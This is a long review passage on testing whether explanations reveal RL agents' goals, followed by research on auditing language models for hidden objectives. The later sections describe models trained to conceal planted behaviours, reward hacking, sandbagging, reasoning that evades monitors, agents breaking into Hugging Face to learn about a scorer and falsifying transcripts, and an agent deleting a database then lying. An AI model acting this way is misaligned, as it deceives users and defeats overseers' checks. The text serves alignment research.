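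Goal identification directly tests whether an explanation lets people name the agent's goal. It takes more work to set up, because each goal needs its own reward function, trained agent and description. It also can't be used with explanations that state the goal, since participants could copy the answer. Gyevnar and Towers would keep the subjective questions alongside it, because a person who is confidently wrong about an agent may be worse off than one who has seen no explanation.

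### Choosing the right clips mattered more than adding maps

In the first of the Pac-Man studies, published in a journal in 2021, Huber, Weitz and colleagues trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents on different rewards and showed video summaries of them to 133 people. Half the participants saw clips that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had selected as important, and the others saw clips chosen at random. Some people in each half also saw saliency maps, drawn in green over the video.

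For each agent, participants ticked up to three objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. The choices were Pac-Man, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. Ghosts turn blue briefly after Pac-Man eats a power pill, and he can eat them while they are blue. Two of the researchers had decided in advance how many points each object was worth for each agent. For the agent rewarded only for power pills, ticking power pills or Pac-Man earned a point and ticking anything else lost one.

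| Clips | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 2.55 |

The selected clips helped significantly, with or without maps. The maps made no difference to people who saw the selected clips, but people who saw random clips did worse with maps than without them.

Participants also described each agent's strategy in their own words, and the maps may have slightly improved these descriptions. Among people who saw the selected clips, the average score was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). Most of the gain came from people noticing that the agent attended to the area around Pac-Man, which describes where it looks rather than its goal. The selected clips, rather than the maps, helped people name the power pills or ghosts that an agent was pursuing.

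Many participants made little use of the maps, and fewer than one in three of their justifications mentioned the green highlighting. The pilot studies suggest this was because the maps were easy to misread. When an agent's attention was spread widely, it had not yet learned what was important, but some people thought it must be good because it seemed to be considering more information. People who already knew about reinforcement learning found the maps easier to interpret, so specialists may get more from them than the general public did.

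### Counterfactuals and three Pac-Man agents

Huber and colleagues used a similar task in 2023 to test GANterfactual-RL, their method for redrawing a frame so that the agent would choose a different action. They trained three new agents.

| Agent | Reward | Correct object | Average game score | Average steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | The game's own score, in which blue ghosts are worth most | Blue ghosts | 2,036 | 708 |
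| Power-pill | Eating power pills only | Power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Fear-ghost | 1 for every step alive | Ghosts | 944 | 6,490 |

Participants saw five frames from each agent's play and the action it took in each. One group saw nothing else. The other two groups could move a slider under each frame to turn it into a counterfactual, generated by GANterfactual-RL for one group and by Olson and colleagues' older method for the other. Participants could tick up to two objects, and got a point for each agent if they ticked the correct object and no wrong ones. Ticking Pac-Man didn't affect the score.

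The average score out of 3 was 0.80 with the frames alone, 1.18 with the older counterfactual method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. Someone who ticked one object other than Pac-Man at random would average 0.6, so people learned very little from the frames alone. Scores with GANterfactual-RL were significantly higher than with the frames alone (p = 0.001) or the older method (p = 0.038).

Huber and colleagues conclude that even the older method helped, but the evidence for this is weaker. They had expected the method to mislead people, so they planned a one-sided test for harm, which gave p = 0.953. A two-sided test of the same data would give roughly p = 0.09.

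Exclusions also made the groups less alike. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group, but analysed 30 from the group without counterfactuals, 28 from the older method's group and 23 from GANterfactual-RL's. They excluded people who gave nonsensical answers, finished unusually fast or never looked at a counterfactual during the task. The last rule could not apply to the group without counterfactuals, so that group may have kept inattentive people like those excluded from the others.

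If all seven people excluded from GANterfactual-RL's group would have scored zero, including them would lower the group's average to 23 × 1.65 / 30, or about 1.27, which is still well above 0.80. The same assumption gives 1.10 for the older method's group. The benefit of having counterfactuals therefore looks fairly secure, but the newer method's advantage over the older one could shrink from 0.47 points to 0.17.

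### Knowing the goal did not help people choose an agent

Huber and colleagues also asked participants which of two agents they would pick to play for them, first to score the most points and then to survive longest. Neither kind of counterfactual improved these choices. The questions were difficult partly because they require knowledge of the game as well as of the agent, so a participant could identify both agents' goals correctly and still choose the wrong agent. For example, the fear-ghost agent lived longest but scored least, although people often assume that an agent that lives longer will collect more points.

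People who understood the agents better were not more satisfied either. After the task on strategies, people without counterfactuals rated their satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than the 3.20 from the older method's group. People who saw GANterfactual-RL's pictures had scored about twice as high as those who saw none, but they were no more satisfied and possibly less (a one-sided test for an improvement gave p = 0.996). Some complained about visual flaws in the pictures. If the researchers had relied on ratings alone, they would have concluded that people were best off without counterfactuals.

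The scoring is a weak test of whether participants identified the agent's goal, because they named only an object and not what the agent was trying to do with it. Someone who thought the fear-ghost agent was chasing ordinary ghosts would have got the same point as someone who saw that it was running away from them.

### Showing people the rewards an agent expects

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked participants more precisely which of each pair of reward sources the agent put first, or whether it was indifferent. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Some participants saw bars showing how much reward the agent expected from each source, and others saw short videos. Half of each group saw scenes selected by HIGHLIGHTS, and the other half saw scenes sampled at random from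 the agent's play.

The study used a motorway driving game with 127 people and Ms. Pac-Man with 159. The bars significantly improved people's answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS did better than random videos only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars did not significantly improve answers overall.

People still had trouble when an agent's priorities were close together. One driving agent, "Fast and Furious", earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. With bars and HIGHLIGHTS, 55 per cent of people correctly ranked speeding up above changing lanes, compared with 44 per cent with bars and random scenes, and 26 and 18 per cent in the two groups that saw videos. In Ms. Pac-Man, at most 31 per cent of any group recognised that one agent valued blue ghosts slightly more than normal pills, which is no better than guessing.

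The Ms. Pac-Man study also shows that an agent's priorities can differ from the ranking of its rewards. A normal pill was worth 1 point and a blue ghost at least 20, but the maze contains so many pills that an agent trained on the unaltered rewards concentrated on pills. Because the rewards alone didn't reveal the correct answers, Septon and colleagues watched each agent play several full games and examined its actions and the values it assigned to them.

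The result for the bars is less impressive than it looks, because the bars displayed the same kind of values that the researchers had used to determine the correct answers, so participants could partly read the answers off them. In the driving game, the agents' reward weights determined the correct order instead, and the bars still helped, though less decisively. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well.

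Huber and colleagues compare the three studies by the share of the maximum score that participants reached. This was 37 per cent with saliency maps and 60 per cent with reward decomposition. They report 50 per cent for their own study, although 1.65 out of 3 is 55 per cent. The methods cannot be ranked by these percentages because the studies used different agents, questions and scoring rules.

### Four goals and four explanations

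Towers and colleagues made a direct comparison possible in 2025 by giving the same people four kinds of explanation. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents:

- "Eat dots" earned 1 for each dot.
- "Eat energy pills and ghosts" earned 1 for each energy pill (another name for a power pill) and 1 for each blue ghost.
- "Survive" earned 0.5 for each step it stayed alive.
- "Lose a life" lost 0.5 for each step it stayed alive, so it did best by dying quickly.

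The researchers chose goals that should lead to visibly different play, and included "lose a life" to see whether people would recognise an agent behaving in a way that made no sense to them. One hundred people recruited online each answered four questions for every type of explanation, giving 400 answers per type, 100 for each goal. With four goals to choose from, guessing at random would be right 25 per cent of the time.

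The first explanation was a video clip of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. The second was a written summary and chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The third was a sentence stating the agent's next action, and the fourth was a SARFA saliency map. The last three columns of the table group the answers by how confident people said they were, with the two lowest ratings combined in one column and the two highest in another.

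| Explanation | Correct overall | Correct when unconfident | Correct when neutral | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of a similar moment | 53.0% | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| Summary of expected rewards | 34.9% | 35% | 33% | 37% |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 33% | 29% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 18% | 25% | 24% |

Participants did clearly better than guessing across all four goals only with the clips. With clips, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right, compared with about 5 expected from guessing. With the other explanations, the number was between 5 and 9.

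### How people confused the goals

With the summary of expected rewards, participants correctly identified the goal 50.5 per cent of the time for "lose a life", but only about 30 per cent of the time on average for the other goals. The "lose a life" agent was the only one that expected negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus sign without understanding anything else about the forecast.

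People who read only the agent's next action identified "survive" 46.5 per cent of the time, but they chose that answer more than any other, in 144 of 400 cases. Someone who chose it that often without looking at the explanation would still identify it in about 36 per cent of the cases where it was correct. Much of their apparent success therefore came from favouring that answer. Towers and colleagues suspect that people are reluctant to believe an agent is trying to die.

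Saliency maps misled people about the agents' goals. For all four goals, the most common answer was wrong. People shown a map of the "lose a life" agent most often said it was eating dots. The researchers' explanation is that a map works only if the features important to the network for a given goal are the ones the viewer considers important. Otherwise, the viewer will make systematic errors.

Even viewers who watched the clips had difficulty when goals overlapped. They recognised "eat energy pills and ghosts" 69.3 per cent of the time but "eat dots" only 40.5 per cent, and they mistook "eat dots" for "eat energy pills and ghosts" more often than they identified it correctly. The two agents travel the same corridors, and an agent after energy pills eats dots along the way, so a few seconds of play may not show which goal an agent has.

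### Confidence without accuracy

When people answered from the clips, they were somewhat more accurate if they felt confident. With the other explanations, confidence barely predicted accuracy. More than half of the answers based on the agent's next action were rated "confident" or "very confident", but only 28 per cent of those were correct. Of the 48 rated "very confident", 20.8 per cent were correct.

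General ratings were no better. When people rated how well each explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal, the clips got 3.56 out of 5 and the sentence about the next action got 3.50, although the clips had led to correct answers almost twice as often. This strongly supports Gyevnar and Towers's objection to relying on ratings. A developer who asked colleagues which of these two explanations they understood better would learn almost nothing about how well each one helped them identify the goal.

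The study has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, there were no attention checks after the introduction, and there were only four questions per explanation. The agents also sometimes played badly, which could have obscured their goals. The median participant finished the whole survey in about 14 minutes, less than a minute per question.

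The study also had no group without an explanation, though the sentence about the next action was almost no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers suggest such a sentence as a possible baseline, and the saliency maps did slightly worse than it. For the clips, ordinary footage of the same agents would have been a more useful baseline. The clips may have succeeded only because people can learn more about a goal by watching an agent than by reading about its next move. The study could not show whether selecting clips by similarity added anything.

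### Planted goals and misgeneralised goals

In all of these studies, the researchers set the goals through the reward. They rewarded the fear-ghost agent for staying alive, so people who recognised its "fear" had worked out which reward function the researchers used. This is useful, but recognising a misgeneralised goal is a different task, because the reward function does not specify that goal.

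An answer key based on rewards can be wrong, because an agent may not learn the goal its reward suggests. If a goal-identification study included the original CoinRun agent, which was rewarded for collecting coins, the official answer would be "collect the coin". A participant who realised that the agent was just heading right would be marked wrong, so explanations that better revealed the agent's real goal would lower their users' scores. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function specifies an agent's goals only indirectly, but their scoring assumes that each agent learned the goal its reward suggests. This assumption is reasonable for their agents, given the agents' survival times and scores.

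Planted goals are also easier to identify. Towers and colleagues chose goals that lead to different play, whereas a misgeneralised goal goes unnoticed because it leads to the same play as the intended one. Clips from ordinary CoinRun levels cannot separate an agent that seeks coins from one that runs to the right, so viewers could do no better than 50 per cent, however carefully they watched. The method that worked best in the 2025 study would therefore fail here. It had a milder form of the same problem with "eat dots" and "eat energy pills and ghosts", which overlap only partly.

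Participants in the 2025 study also knew that one of four descriptions was correct. A developer with a misgeneralised agent has no such list, and the first description that comes to mind is the intended goal. People who have to describe an agent's behaviour in their own words may not mention goals much. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), observers watched agents learning to cross a frozen lake and commented on what they saw. Of 264 separate statements, 23 were about the agent's goals, such as "It is trying to avoid the ice", while 50 were about how it made decisions. This suggests that a list prompts people to think about an agent in a way they otherwise might not, but the study was about learning and did not measure how well people can name a goal when they try.

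Finally, most participants were members of the public, and developers differ from them in ways that could matter. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that the main users of explanations in practice are engineers debugging their own models. An engineer can spend days on one agent, knows how it was trained and can ask for more explanations. However, Towers and colleagues found that participants' background, including their prior knowledge of AI, did little to predict their accuracy.

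We can therefore learn more about misgeneralisation from the failures in these studies than from the successes. If people can't pick a planted and visibly different goal from a list of four after seeing a saliency map, they are unlikely to discover an unlisted goal from the same map, unless expertise makes a very large difference. But even if people can recognise a planted goal from clips or counterfactuals, there is little reason to expect that they would recognise a misgeneralised one.

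### In defence of planted goals

Planting goals is defensible because nobody can mark an answer without knowing the correct one. If researchers asked people to name the goal of an agent whose goal was in doubt, they could count how many people agreed, but not how many were right. Planting the goal through the reward is the simplest way to know the answer, and researchers can set aside an explanation that fails this easy test before spending time on a harder test.

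Rachum and colleagues propose a way to avoid asking for the goal at all. In their planned benchmark, a language model that writes code gets a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, and tries to repair the agent. The score is

(P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

where P_broken is the agent's performance before the repair, P_post its performance afterwards, and P_clean that of an agent without the fault. A complete repair scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The researchers would compare each method with two controls, one in which the model gets no explanation method and another in which it gets a plain description of the fault. They predict that some explanations will do worse than none, because they draw attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

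The paper describes several of its planned faults as cases of goal misgeneralisation, but by the usual definition most are closer to reward misspecification. One fault cuts the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, and an agent that then settles for small treasures is doing what its reward favours. Better candidates are faults where the conditions change but the code has no error, such as when an agent that learned to cool a data centre in summer has to do it in winter. Even then, poor performance might come from a loss of competence rather than a wrong goal.

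A programmer can also repair an agent without knowing what was wrong with it. For example, a programmer could fix the CoinRun agent by scattering the coins and retraining it, without ever learning that it had been running to the right. Rachum and colleagues accept that a method might raise the repair score without helping people understand the agent. This may not matter to a developer who only wants a working agent, but it matters a great deal to an outside evaluator who has to decide whether someone else's agent is safe to use and cannot retrain it.

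### A study of goals that nobody planted

Researchers could establish the correct answer without planting a goal by observing how the agent behaves in changed environments, instead of relying on its reward. They would need agents with different learned goals and the same reward, and earlier experiments suggest two ways to get them. One is to move the coin in a small share of CoinRun training levels for some agents and not for others, as Langosco and colleagues did. This should produce both coin-seekers and agents that run right, with the same reward and nearly the same training. The other is to retrain with different random seeds, which was enough to give Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents different preferences.

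The researchers would then establish each agent's goal by running it many times in levels where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour, with the coin moved or the end wall made permeable. They would exclude any agent that could no longer play competently in these levels. Participants would see only explanations based on ordinary levels, in which all the agents behave alike.

Participants should include people who develop such agents. They should first say in their own words what they think each agent pursues, and only then choose from a list of goals. The wrong answers on the list need to fit what participants have seen. In CoinRun, "collect the coin", "run right" and "reach the wall" would all fit, but "avoid the coin" would not. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) used a similar four-option test for language models, in which another model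 wrote the three wrong answers after reading the same responses as the participants. About half the agents should have the intended goal, so that a participant who suspects every agent scores no better than one who trusts them all.

People can still argue about the wording of a named goal, so participants should also predict what each agent will do somewhere new. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) provides a model for this. Its participants watched ten videos of an agent that started in one room of a small maze. They then saw it start in a different room, where it performed badly, and had to choose which of three videos showed what it did next. In a separate task, they predicted whether it would reach its target.

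Frost and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the ten videos: at random, by how decisive the agent was, and by steering it into unusual parts of the maze and then letting it act on its own. The last method led to the best predictions in one of the two tasks. It also comes closer to revealing a misgeneralised goal, because it shows the agent outside its usual routes. But like RACCER, it can show only situations that the agent could reach in the training environment.

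The proposed study would need several comparison groups. One would see ordinary footage without an explanation, which would show whether participants could tell the agents apart by chance or through some small difference in play. Another would be told each agent's goal, which would show how well people can predict behaviour once they know it. A third would get no explanation but could spend the same amount of time building levels and running the agent in them. If that group did best, testing would be a better use of a developer's time than explanations.

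Researchers have to calibrate an explanation method on agents whose goals they can check before anyone relies on it for an agent that is too expensive or dangerous to test freely. This design allows that calibration, although it works only for agents whose goals the researchers can already discover by testing, and nobody needs an explanation for those. The calibration still depends on the tests. If every agent in the study had learned to pursue something that the researchers never thought to vary, they would mark a participant who spotted it as wrong.

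## Finding hidden objectives in language-model agents

Unlike a Pac-Man agent, a language model can answer questions about why it acted as it did, because it learned from text before reinforcement learning shaped how it responds and acts. But its answers come from the same training as the rest of its behaviour, and they may be wrong. The model may be concealing something. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites a news report that a coding agent from Replit deleted a company's live database and then lied about it to the user. The model may also be sincere but mistaken, since training can instil a habit that the model cannot put into words.

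Testers of language-model agents vary prompts instead of mazes, and there are far more possible prompts than mazes. A hidden objective might show only when a user mentions a particular employer or law.

### Four teams and one planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a language model and had teams of people look for it. According to Li and colleagues, the objective came from training the model with an exploitable reward model, a network that scores answers in place of a person but gives high scores to some answers people would not want. The model therefore learned to seek high scores, and further training taught it to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the objective.

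This is an encouraging result on a harder task than picking a planted Pac-Man goal from a list, but it comes from four teams and one model. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a later game in which seeing only the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed. People who have played such a game know the answer, so researchers cannot use them again to compare another set of tools.

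### 56 models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, with one of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and another is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

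The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour had appeared. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers rewrote the confessions to remove the admission and trained the models on the new versions. For half the models, they also trained against the original confessions.

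The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it named ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
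| Target writes the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words for the target's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model, which writes many varied inputs and returns all the results. Without the helper, the investigator often underused its tools. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

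Tools that read or alter the target's activations helped only with some models. One target was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which picked out features related to regulation and criticism of government. With the two best helper tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16. None of the activation tools helped find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. Having the target write the user's messages helped, because the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

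Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents. Its overall success rate was 58.0 per cent, which implies a rate of only about 31 per cent on models trained on conversations. This is probably because a model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour will produce similar text when given a passage to continue. A model that acquires a wrong goal through reinforcement learning has probably never read a description of that goal, so the models trained on conversations seem more similar to it. When those models had also received the stricter training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

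### Evidence that the investigator could not use

Some tools found relevant evidence without improving the investigator's answers. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Another target became more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. The investigator read summaries that described this directly but concluded that the model was flattering its user. People made a similar error when they watched clips of a Pac-Man agent eating dots and named the wrong goal.

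Bad evidence did more harm, because models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may use the tools better.

The investigator had ten guesses, which makes the success rates generous. The rates also don't show how often it would wrongly accuse a model with no planted behaviour, because every target had one. Some of the behaviours are not strictly hidden objectives, because constant flattery is visible in ordinary conversation and a model can invent citations without pursuing any goal. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, so goals that emerge more diffusely could be harder to find.

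### Training a model to admit its objective

If a model could state its objective but conceals it, designers can try to make it more forthcoming. Li and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using 385 school-level questions. In each training example, the model answers a question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. Every question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, making 770 examples, none of which involves a hidden objective.

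The researchers then gave the model four long tasks, each with an open objective and a hidden one. In one task it had to book flights for a group of visitors, while confidential instructions told it to use only American Airlines, although the flights cost far more. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had a hidden objective and scored its answers with the formula

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

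Precision is the share of admissions that are true, and recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits. The original model denied everything and scored 0. The retrained model scored 0.98. It falsely confessed in at most 1 per cent of the cases where it had no hidden objective.

The retrained model was less reliable about what the objective was. The researchers divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. They recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the details from the retrained model, depending on the task, and none from the original. Giving the retrained model an innocent cover story reduced what it revealed in only one of the four tasks.

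Variations on the training suggest why it worked. When the model trained only on the admissions, with the wrong answers already written for it, it later revealed no details. It apparently had to learn to make the mistakes as well as admit them. In another variation, the researchers used difficult questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to judge its answers by the facts removed most of the benefit, while training it to judge them by its own mistaken beliefs restored much of it. So the model seems to have learned to report what it believed, which is what an interrogator needs.

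The retraining also made the model less obedient to the system prompt, the text in which a developer sets the model's task. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, the model followed the system prompt 61 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent before the retraining. In the main experiment, the order to keep the objective secret came from the system prompt, so some of the confessions might reflect disobedience more than honesty, although Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause.

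A larger problem is that the hidden objectives were also in the system prompt, so the model could confess by repeating text it had just read. It confessed whether or not it had managed to carry out the objective, so the interrogation recovered its instructions and not necessarily what it pursued. A learned goal is not written anywhere the model can read. For example, the model that came to pursue the position of answer "A" might sincerely report that it tries to give the correct answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to trained-in objectives, and that a model may be unable to put such an objective into words even if it is willing to.

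### A map, a plan and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, without relying on the model's reports about itself. The model reads a grid as text and moves one square at a time towards a goal given in its prompt.

The agent made more mistakes in grids that were larger or had more walls. But rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence against a proxy such as "go right", since an agent that relied on a direction would have done worse in some of the altered grids.

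Other objects also affected the agent's behaviour, though. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent always collected the key and reached the goal. When there was a key but no door, it still collected the key in 17 per cent of runs. In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in matching grids without a key.

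Langosco and colleagues' agent also collected keys it did not need, but it had trained in mazes where keys led to reward. Here the researchers suspect that the language model associates keys with progress because its training data included text about games. They also report that 75 per cent of its mistaken moves in the grids without a door were towards the key. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share would have been towards the key by chance, especially as the agent made few mistakes in those grids.

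To find out whether the agent's mistakes came from a wrong belief or a wrong goal, the researchers trained a small network to predict from the agent's activations whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The small network was right about 70 per cent of the time. Its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest grids, but its predictions about walls were much less reliable.

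The researchers then calculated the best moves on this reconstructed map. If the agent makes a move that is wrong in the real grid but right on the map, it may be pursuing the correct goal with a mistaken idea of where things are.

| Density of walls (0 = open, 1 = maze) | Moves that were right in the real grid | Moves that were right on the agent's map | Mistakes that were right on the agent's map |
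|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Across all the grids, the map accounted for an average of 57.9 per cent of the mistakes. This helps to identify mistakes caused by false beliefs, which behaviour alone cannot do, but the figure probably overstates how many were. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring an agent closer to its goal, so a map that misplaces the goal by a square or two can make a mistaken move look right by luck. The map accounted for the most mistakes in sparse grids, where this can happen most easily. Overall, it explained the agent's moves slightly less well than the real grid did.

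Another set of probes tested whether the agent's plans could be decoded. After the agent had written out its reasoning, the best probe predicted its next move 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent beforehand and 25 per cent for guessing. Longer plans were easier to decode before the reasoning, but even then the probe predicted five moves in a row only 7.3 per cent of the time. The map also became harder to decode after the reasoning. An investigator who examined the network only before or only after the reasoning would therefore miss some of this information.

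The evidence that the agent uses this map is weak. Replacing activations changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once, whereas editing a Sokoban agent's plans reliably redirected that agent. The prompt also named the goal, so the researchers could show how the agent represents an assigned goal but did not have to discover an unknown one.

### When reasoning stops mentioning shortcuts

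Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text can serve as an explanation and is far easier to read than a network's activations. However, it may omit what caused the decision, and training can make it less faithful.

Suppose designers penalise a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies to its written reasoning. The model would probably mention shortcuts less often. It might still take as many as before, but someone who monitored only its reasoning would think it had improved.

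A model penalised for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. If the shortcut still earns reward, the model loses less reward by leaving it out of the reasoning than by giving it up. The training then rewards explanations that look good, regardless of what the model does.

Google avoids using the output of its monitors as a training signal so that written reasoning stays useful for monitoring. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by thezvi, quotes this policy from Google's safety report on its language model Argon. The review describes Argon's reasoning as readable by default, but adds that the model can often defeat monitoring when it has an incentive to, although this reduces its performance on hard tasks. This suggests that written reasoning is better evidence when a task is hard enough that the model needs to write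 down its steps.

### Inferring a motive after an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged from the agents' written reasoning and messages to each other that their main objective was to learn how an automated scorer would grade them, rather than to steal the answers.

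The circumstances support this reading. The agents already had a general way to produce the expected answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Stealing the answers would not have helped them pass that check, but information about the scorer might have. The situation worked like a distinguishing environment, although nobody had designed it as one.

The inference still has serious limits. The investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, had six days to study about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and might have deceived the investigators. Many transcripts had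 gaps, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of them. The investigators could not run their own tests on the other model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack.

The conclusion also assumes that the agents' written reasoning was broadly faithful. As some evidence for this, agents that wanted to alter the records of their actions did not seem interested in manipulating their reasoning. Even so, the finding concerns a means more than an end. Learning about the scorer helped agents get a passing score, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. The investigation did not examine how training had produced this behaviour.

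### What correct feedback cannot guarantee

If designers could train a model to answer every question honestly, they could find out about its plans and its surroundings by asking it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that feedback on a model's answers cannot guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is always correct during training.

The proof depends on a distinction between truth and honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it reports what the agent considers most probable. Suppose someone asks about a fact Y after the agent has observed o. The answer y is honest if, for every alternative answer ŷ,

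P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | o)

where P_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. An agent with false beliefs can therefore be honest and wrong.

Designers might train an agent to answer questions about the weather and mark its answers using a wind gauge. Because the gauge works throughout training, an honest agent gets full marks, but so does an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer it expects the designers to accept. Later the gauge jams at zero during a storm, and both agents can tell from other instruments that the wind is strong. The honest agent reports a strong wind, but the simulator reports calm because designers who trust the gauge would mark that as correct.

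The argument has three steps:

1. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the honest agent and the simulator both earn the highest possible reward there.
2. A training method that is indifferent between agents with the highest reward may therefore produce either one.
3. If the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside training, the simulator gives a dishonest answer there.

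The paper shows more generally that goal misgeneralisation is possible whenever training is ambiguous between two goals that diverge substantially outside training. The outcome is worse if the evaluator does make mistakes in training and the agent can learn to predict them. The simulator then gets more reward than an honest agent, so every agent that is optimal in training is a simulator.

The theorem shows what training may produce, but not how likely that outcome is. It mainly assumes that the training method doesn't favour any optimal agent over another. Real methods probably do, because of their inductive biases. Those biases could favour honesty or simulation, and the proof does not establish which. The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally throughout the training conditions, never misperceives what it observes, and divides the world into the same variables as its designers.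 If a model's concepts don't match ours, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be.

There are still several ways to make progress. The paper proves that, on questions designers can check, sufficiently capable and well-informed agents are honest exactly when they are truthful, so rewarding correct answers can encourage honesty. Designers can also train agents on more situations where honesty and simulation call for different answers, provided they know the right answers. Honesty may also generalise further than the theorem guarantees. Li and colleagues' model learned to admit errors on school questions and also admitted hidden instructions, even though nothing in its training required this.

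Another option is feedback that depends on more than behaviour. The paper suggests using interpretability methods, perhaps to reward a model when its answer matches what its activations indicate it believes. The theorem would not rule this out, because such feedback would distinguish the honest agent from the simulator. But training could also change the activations so that the model earns the reward without becoming honest, just as penalising shortcuts in written reasoning could remove them from the text but not from the behaviour.
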